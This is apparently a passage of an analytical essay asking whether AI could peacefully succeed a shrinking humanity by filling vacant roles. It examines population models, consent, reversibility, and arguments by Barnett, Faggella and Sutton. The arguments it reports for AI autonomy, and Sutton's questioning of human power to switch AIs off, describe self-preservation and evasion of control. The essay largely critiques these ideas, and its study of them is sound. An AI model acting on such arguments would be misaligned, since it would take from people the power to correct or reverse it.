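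But according to Chin and colleagues, people also need to find out what is happening, decide what to do, and act on it. If machines hold every job that involves checking the town's buses, the residents can still set the goals but can't tell whether anyone is meeting them. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without AI gaining it. If nobody left in a shrunken town understands the waterworks, a software failure can cut off the water even though no machine has taken charge.

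### A model of two populations

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers a mathematical version of the idea that AI will treat people well as long as it depends on them. It models people and AI as two populations that affect each other's growth. Each copy of an AI system either spends some of its resources on a service to people or uses them all to make more copies. Serving people therefore slows copying in ordinary times. But occasionally a failure hits every copy of a system at once, and people are more likely to repair copies that have served them. As a result, a system in which some copies serve people can outgrow one in which none do.

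Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each AI generation, *c* the share of a copy's resources that serving people costs, and *a* the AI's capacity to repair itself divided by people's capacity to repair it. If people always repair the right copies, and offer no other reward, natural selection favours systems in which the share of copies serving people is

*f* = *p* / *c* − (1 − *p*)*a*,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. If failures have a 2 per cent chance and serving costs 10 per cent, then *f* is 20 per cent when AI can't repair itself at all. It falls to zero once AI can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can.

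Lo and Zhao then assume that the human population would grow without AI, that copies serving people make it grow faster, and that the other copies make it grow more slowly or shrink. These effects become stronger as the amount of AI per person increases. People survive in the long run only if *f* stays above a threshold. The threshold is 50 per cent if one copy's service does as much good as another copy's neglect does harm, and there is no limit to AI's influence. If *f* stays below the threshold and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population falls to zero.

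The result is different if AI depends entirely on people for repairs. As the population shrinks, people can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI. Its harmful influence then weakens, and the human population can't fall to zero. Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on when failures happen to strike. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in this timing, *f* rose above the threshold soon enough to save people in 52 per cent.

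In this model, the human population would grow if AI left it alone, so when people die out, AI is the cause, and the vacancy argument's independence premise is false. But one part of the model also applies to falling birth rates. In their simulations, Lo and Zhao make people's capacity for repairs proportional to population. Suppose AI begins with a twentieth of people's capacity, so that *f* is about 15 per cent. After one generation at a fertility rate of 0.8, people have 38 per cent of their former capacity, *a* rises to 0.13, and *f* falls to 7 per cent. After another generation, *f* is zero. In this example, AI has no incentive to serve the people who remain, even though it did nothing to lower births.

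That calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Lo and Zhao assume AI's effects on human population growth rather than deriving them from an account of how people earn or spend. They also admit that the main quantities are hard to estimate. When they tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, *f* passed the threshold in only 2.4 per cent of them. When people also gave helpful AI a modest reward in ordinary times, the figure was 36 per cent. With more favourable ranges for four of the quantities, it was 99.7 per cent. The model is useful for showing that dependence protects people only if they can repair AI and choose which AI to repair, but not for estimating how likely people are to die out.

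### Roles that are never vacant

So far a role has meant a job that someone or something has to do. Many roles are functions of this kind, where what matters is the result. If a machine lifts a patient safely, the patient has what she needed. But some roles, such as voter, juror and parent, are standings, which people hold because they belong to a family or a political community.

Suppose software could predict every vote in a town perfectly. The town could save money by cancelling the election and installing the predicted winner. The residents would get the same mayor, but most would object because the decision was theirs to make. Part of a juror's role is the function of judging evidence, which a machine might do more accurately. But a defendant is also entitled to have fellow citizens decide whether to punish him, and a machine that isn't a citizen can't provide that. A robot can feed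 a child and teach her to read, and an orphan might come to love it. But it would be odd to say the robot had taken over a parent's job the way it might take over a driver's.

Standings, such as being a voter or a parent, don't become vacant when the population shrinks. A clerk's death leaves a job open at the town hall, but a voter's death only shortens the electoral roll. A couple who have no children don't leave a parent's role unfilled, because there is no child who needs a parent. Machines could therefore fill every vacancy in a country without gaining a vote, and these standings would end with the last people who held them.

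People could decide to give machines standing. If AIs turn out to be conscious and have interests of their own, there may be good reasons to let them vote. But admitting a new member to a community is different from filling a gap in it, and the existing members would have to make that decision. It would be a major one, because in the country where machines hold 94 per cent of the roles, giving each machine a vote would leave the human workers outnumbered by 17 to 1.

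This explains why someone might welcome a machine in the care home and reject one on the village council. A councillor reads reports and compares prices, which a machine can do. She also exercises authority over her neighbours as one of them, and a shortage of candidates does not entitle a machine to do that. The village could instead share a council with a neighbouring village, or hold meetings where everyone votes.

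However, keeping the standings may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out the laws. Voters would keep their standing but lose most of the power it gave them. They would be in much the same position as the King, with officials acting in their name and rarely asking them anything.

### Who needs the work done?

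After three generations at a fertility rate of 0.8, a country that keeps all its roles has 18 of them for each human worker. People could use some of the extra work. For example, every child might have a private tutor, and every old person a nurse at any hour. But a care home no longer needs a night shift after its last resident dies, so a machine that keeps working that shift isn't filling a vacancy.

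If the economy still doesn't shrink, it has to serve something else. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible economy that looks healthy by the usual measures but devotes almost all its activity to computing infrastructure and calculations that no human understands or wants. Kelly's machine consumers would have a similar effect. A job in a factory that makes chips for other machines may never have belonged to a person, in which case nobody vacated it. The vacancy argument therefore can't justify the part of the machine economy that would matter most in a complete succession.

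Some human work would be worth doing even if no people benefited from it. If the last astronomer at an observatory dies and a machine continues her survey of the sky, the machine fills a vacant role. The same is true if the last warden of a wetland dies and a machine takes over. But the work is worth continuing because the knowledge is valuable or the birds need the water, and those reasons would be just as good if the astronomer and the warden were still alive.

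## What a peaceful handover to AI would require

Successionists often promise that AI would replace people peacefully. The vacancy argument seems to suit this promise, because a machine that takes an empty place doesn't have to push anyone out. But "peaceful" can mean that a handover involves little violence, or that the people giving something up have agreed to it. A burglary is peaceful compared with an armed robbery, but the householder hasn't agreed to give up her property.

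### Four meanings of "peaceful"

A handover to AI could be peaceful in any of four senses, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. Bloodless: nobody dies because of it.
2. Unforced: nobody brings it about by force or deception.
3. Agreed: the people who live through it accept it, knowing what they are accepting and having a real chance to refuse.
4. Reversible: for as long as there are people, they keep the power to refuse the next step and to take back what they have handed over.

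The llamas who sterilised the chimps forced the handover, though without bloodshed. An AI that fills only vacant roles also takes them without bloodshed, because nobody has to die to free the post. It could still kill people afterwards, especially if the post is in an army.

An AI that fills only vacated roles meets only half the requirements for an unforced handover. No one has to be forced out of an empty post, but people who might want it can still be deceived, for example if a town hall lies to a school-leaver about whether there is a job.

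A vacant post doesn't mean that people have agreed to let AI fill it, and the vacancy makes it easier to forget to ask them. When a machine is about to replace a clerk, she is the obvious person to ask. Once she has retired, the town hall may ask nobody, although residents will have to deal with the machine for years. Vacancies also make a handover harder to reverse. If the last engineer at the waterworks retires without training an apprentice, the town loses her knowledge.

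### Who has to agree, and to what?

Who has to agree to a handover should depend on what people are handing over. Each care home resident can decide about sensors in her own room, and the town can vote on handing over its town hall, but nobody can vote away another person's vote or her freedom to have children. If everyone had to agree on everything, one resident could keep sensors out of every room in the home, and if a majority could decide everything, it could vote away other people's rights.

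People can also approve each machine without approving the combined result. A town might approve forty machines over forty years, each time comparing the machine with an empty post, and never vote on whether machines should run the town. Consent is harder to interpret when people need help. An old man with nobody to help him at three in the morning will probably accept a robot. His consent is sincere, but his alternative is a wet bed, so accepting the robot doesn't show that he prefers it to a nurse.

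Even unanimous agreement covers only the people who gave it. Their grandchildren will live with the result and can refuse it only if it is still reversible. Every generation makes some permanent choices for the next, such as draining a marsh, but these leave the grandchildren able to govern the land and correct other mistakes. Giving away the power to govern would take that ability from them. Reversibility therefore matters much more when handing over armies and governments than when handing over cafés.

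### Barnett's aristocrats and children

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes violent from peaceful human disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and authority but keep living alongside AIs without major violence or catastrophe. Barnett wouldn't call it peaceful if AIs made the atmosphere too hot for people to survive, stole humanity's wealth and left it destitute, or subverted the law until people had no rights.

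Barnett borrows a comparison with the aristocracy from another writer. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class owned most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries, that class had lost its dominance. Yet many landowners prospered, some by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Barnett thinks people could likewise lose influence to AI and still live better, and that some might join the AIs by uploading their minds.

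People could become richer even if their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose they own everything in an economy worth 100, and AI then makes the economy 300 times as large while their share falls to 1 per cent. They now own 300, three times as much as before. But the supply of seaside land or of a minister's attention doesn't grow with the economy. Both tend to go to the highest bidder, and AIs, with 99 per cent of the wealth, could outbid people for them.

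Barnett argues that minds with the same capacities deserve the same freedoms, whatever they are made of. He asks why we should refuse an equally capable AI what we allow a child, who can grow up, take on an adult's freedoms and perhaps become powerful. He expects advanced AIs to have rich goals and probably experiences that matter morally. To make the usual view of alignment look strange, he imagines parents who have their genetically engineered children "aligned" to serve them and rewrite the children's minds if they develop a harmless wish of their own. He also thinks freedom is safer, since AIs that can pursue their aims legally have less reason to rebel. But he would grant AIs freedom gradually, because we know much less about them than about children.

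Barnett's idea of peaceful disempowerment allows AIs to displace people as well as fill vacated roles, because on his account an AI that wins a clerk's job by being better at it does nothing wrong. The process involves no bloodshed and little force, but people needn't have agreed to it or be able to reverse it. It also ends with people and AIs sharing power, so a successionist can't use it to show that a future without people would be peaceful.

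The comparison with aristocrats is weaker than it looks, because their descendants stayed in the society that replaced their rule. An earl's great-granddaughter belonged to a family that no longer controlled the county, but she could train as a doctor, vote, and join the new rulers, who were human like her, by standing for Parliament. In a world run by AIs, people's descendants could join the rulers only if uploading worked and they wanted it. In a country with a fertility rate of 0.8, there would also be few descendants to benefit from the new wealth.

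Aristocrats also ruled over other people, who could justly complain about it. AIs that don't exist have no complaint, so people wrong nobody by governing themselves without them. The comparison becomes much stronger if someone creates AIs with interests of their own. But aristocrats seldom gave up power just because others deserved it. In 1911 the House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws after the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote it.

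In the comments on Barnett's essay, Lukas Finnveden argued that commoners had gained on aristocrats by earning wages, but doubted that AIs could do the same. Cheap copying would keep their wages close to their running costs, and most owners would prefer obedient AIs. Barnett replied that freed slaves also started with almost nothing and gained some autonomy through paid work. He added that AIs might earn more than subsistence while they were scarce, or for longer if regulation made new ones expensive. If Finnveden is right, AIs would need large gifts, or some less peaceful method, to gain the power Barnett expects them to have.

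The comparison with children has problems too. A child who grows up gets one vote, whereas an AI with an adult's freedoms might have a million copies within a week. Children need the same air and hospitals as their parents, so laws that suit the young mostly suit the old as well, but an AI may not share those needs. Parents, like anyone else, can also pass on only what is theirs, so even a childless widow who may leave her house to anyone, perhaps one day to an AI, can't leave it her seat on the council.

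### A worthy successor

Barnett is concerned with how power passes to AI, while Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more concerned with which AI receives it. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it further. The audience, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, applauded loudly.

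Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and let it direct its own evolution, though only a select group would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, and a few anonymous remarks are too little evidence to tell how common such views are in AI companies.

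A successor can be worthy without coming to power peacefully. If all that matters is how far the flame spreads, people's agreement matters only when it helps the flame spread. The people the biologist would leave behind have presumably not agreed to his plan. The title of the Martin Rees episode of Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, gives the British cosmologist's condition for stepping aside, which is that the AIs are conscious. But consciousness alone doesn't entitle anyone to another person's place, any more than it entitles your neighbour to your house.

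*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), sets stricter conditions. People should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs only after getting strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should also have stable preferences, reason well about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. They should first prove themselves in less important roles, such as running a company.

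Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handover to require some distinct decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, which people could vote on. He answers the worry that people would lose their say by arguing that they already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that they could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what happened beyond it. But voters can dismiss a representative, and the essay's "no lock-in" condition gives people no way to change the AIs, since it only allows AIs to change their own values.

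The essay also argues that a handover could benefit billions of digital minds for every human who loses a say. If so, the benefit might justify the loss. But those humans would still have lost something, so this argument can't support the claim that nobody has a complaint.

### Preferring one's own kind

The critic who imagined the llamas and chimps admits it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires human bodies. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't have her family sterilised to make way for cleverer, kinder people. One reader replied that he has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, but works hard to resist it. He also suggested that some successionists may be imagining AIs they would love as people love their grandchildren.

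If people would rather have human successors, a handover to AI against their wishes isn't agreed, however admirable the AIs are. A preference for one's own kind can't show that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, but people don't need to show that to refuse, just as a woman who refuses to sell her house doesn't have to prove that it is the best in the street.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why some people want AI successors. He argues that many people who build AI are under a painful strain. They want to think of themselves as good but know the arguments that their work could end in disaster, and the prospect of becoming obsolete is sad in itself. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves the strain, so it can spread whether or not it is true. It also draws on familiar ideas, such as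 that AIs are our children or that nobody can stop progress.

Explaining why a belief is attractive doesn't refute it. Kulveit accepts this and puts his arguments against successionism in an appendix. A reader still complained that he had psychoanalysed his opponents before answering them, and said that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about those people and had made notes. His explanation is more useful as a warning to check comforting beliefs. The idea that AI takes only empty places is also comforting, particularly to companies that sell AI, so it is worth checking whether any people applied for a role before calling it vacant.

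In the appendix, Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to use force or trickery. A couple who choose to have one child have not chosen an AI to inherit their country, so population decline is not a voluntary handover, though it may seem like one because many people are already choosing to have fewer children. Kulveit also warns against confusing persuasion with moral progress, because some personas of the chatbot GPT-4o have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights. If AIs helped persuade people to accept a handover, we would need to know how before treating their acceptance as agreement.

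### Would people accept replacement?

Pollsters don't appear to have asked people directly whether they would accept replacement by AI, but related surveys suggest that most Americans would not. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports that in 2023, 69 per cent of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about that prospect. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

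Many people want a human involved even if AI is better at the task. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81 per cent wanted both a human and an AI to read medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate. Only 15 per cent of Americans would take a job with an AI as their direct supervisor, according to ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026).

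Some young voters are more willing to let AI take over government functions. The political scientist Robert Wyllie told The Washington Times (2025) that this reflects dissatisfaction with human government more than optimism about technology. If he is right, better government might change their minds.

All these surveys are American, and most of their questions are about AI in general or about jobs that people could still do. A patient who wants a doctor to check her scan might feel differently if the only radiologist within a hundred miles had retired. A government can't assume from these surveys that people agree to succession, but the surveys also don't show how people in a shrinking town would vote on bringing in a single machine.

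### If people come back

Suppose machines have taken 94 per cent of the roles in the country with a fertility rate of 0.8, and after three generations the rate rises to 3. Each generation is now about 43 per cent larger than the last, so the workforce takes about eight generations, or 240 years, to regain its original size. The first larger generation needs back only two or three of every 100 roles, and whoever controls the machines could hardly claim that giving up so few would be a hardship.

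The newcomers' claims depend on the role. A young woman who wants to be a clerk can claim a fair chance of good work, or a share of the income the machines produce, but not a particular job. She has a stronger claim to take part in governing, because she has that right as a citizen and her grandparents were not entitled to give it away.

One might answer that long possession creates rights. In many countries, someone who openly occupies land for long enough can become its owner, partly because he has built his life there. If the AI is a tool, it has no life to disrupt. Its owner may have come to rely on the income, but can be compensated with money. If the AI has interests of its own, removing it from the role without notice could wrong it, much as dismissing a clerk without notice after thirty years would wrong the clerk.

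A human town clerk eventually retires and the next generation gets a turn, but an AI may never retire, so a post it fills might never be empty again. Fixed terms would help. The town could give an AI the post for ten years, then advertise the post and keep the AI only if no suitable person applied.

Barnett would presumably ask why an AI with interests should give way to a person who is no better at the job. The town could reply that the AI had accepted those terms, but its acceptance might mean little. A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that an AI company could ask its model to sign away its rights, and the model would do so. It would be fairer to settle the question before creating such AIs. A company that fills empty posts with AIs that mind losing them is much like a man who promises to keep a house free for its owner's return and then lets it to a family. Both the owner and the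 family then have a complaint against him.

People may not agree on whether an AI has interests. Experts consulted for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median estimate that, ten years after the first digital mind is created, 60 per cent of citizens would believe that such minds exist. The majority might then see the AI clerk as a colleague about to lose her job, while a large minority saw it as office equipment.

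Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, questions whether people should be able to switch AIs off. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Few parents would, but if the child grew up to be mayor, voters could still remove her from office without harming her. People could likewise keep the power to take a role back from an AI without having the power to destroy it.

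People who kept the power to take roles back from AI would need the skills to use it. Airline pilots practise flying by hand because the autopilot usually does it for them, and a shrinking town would need a few people who could run the waterworks. People would also need some way to enforce a promise to return a role. In 1483 Richard, Duke of Gloucester, was governing England as Protector for his twelve-year-old nephew, Edward V, but he took the crown himself within three months of the boy's accession.

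### Five cases

The table applies the four meanings of "peaceful" to five cases.

| Case | Bloodless | Unforced | Agreed | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A care home with no applicants uses a machine | Yes | Yes, if residents know it is a machine | Yes, if the home asks them | Yes, with a short contract |
| A bank stops hiring graduates | Yes | Yes, if it hasn't misled them | By the clerks, but not the graduates | Less so each year |
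| A shrinking country automates its army | At first | At first | Perhaps, by a free vote | Only with strong safeguards |
| A population recovers and finds its places taken | So far | Depends on what happens when people ask for them back | Only by earlier generations | Depends on the answer they get |
| A last generation dies out by choice in AI company | Yes | Yes, if nobody manipulated it | Yes, if each person was free to choose | While people can still have children |

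The care home can meet all four standards fairly easily. Honesty may be the hardest part, because a resident with dementia could mistake the voice at night for a nurse's. Staff can remind her that it is a machine, and if she can't decide for herself, whoever is legally responsible for her care can decide for her.

The bank could start hiring graduates again, but only while it still has clerks who can train them. A change of policy would also come too late for a graduate who was turned away at 22 and is now 40. Even if the bank was honest throughout, its handover was peaceful only in the first two senses.

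The army is the most dangerous case, even though robots might save soldiers' lives and parliament might approve them in a free vote. If a later parliament voted to bring back human soldiers and the commander refused, there might be too few soldiers left to make him obey that vote or any later one. To keep the handover reversible, the country would need enough human soldiers to resist an unlawful order, or several independent authorities that could each disable the machines.

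A handover that seemed peaceful may prove less so when the human population recovers. Machines might fill vacated roles for ninety years with everyone's goodwill because nobody wants the roles back. If a young woman then asks for a seat on the council and gets a fair chance at one, the handover is still peaceful. If guards turn her away, the machines are now holding the role by force, even though they have only stayed where they were.

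The last generation could come closer to a fully peaceful handover than the bank. Suppose nobody manipulated people into childlessness, everyone who wants a child is free to have one, and the AIs are good company for the old, as Shiller hopes. People can change their minds as long as some of them can still have children, and after that nobody will be born who could object. But the choice would narrow much earlier in practice. When only 200 people are left, a couple who want a daughter have to consider that she may have no classmates and may spend her old age without any other humans. To keep the choice open, people would have to reconsider while there are still enough of them for a child to grow up among other children.
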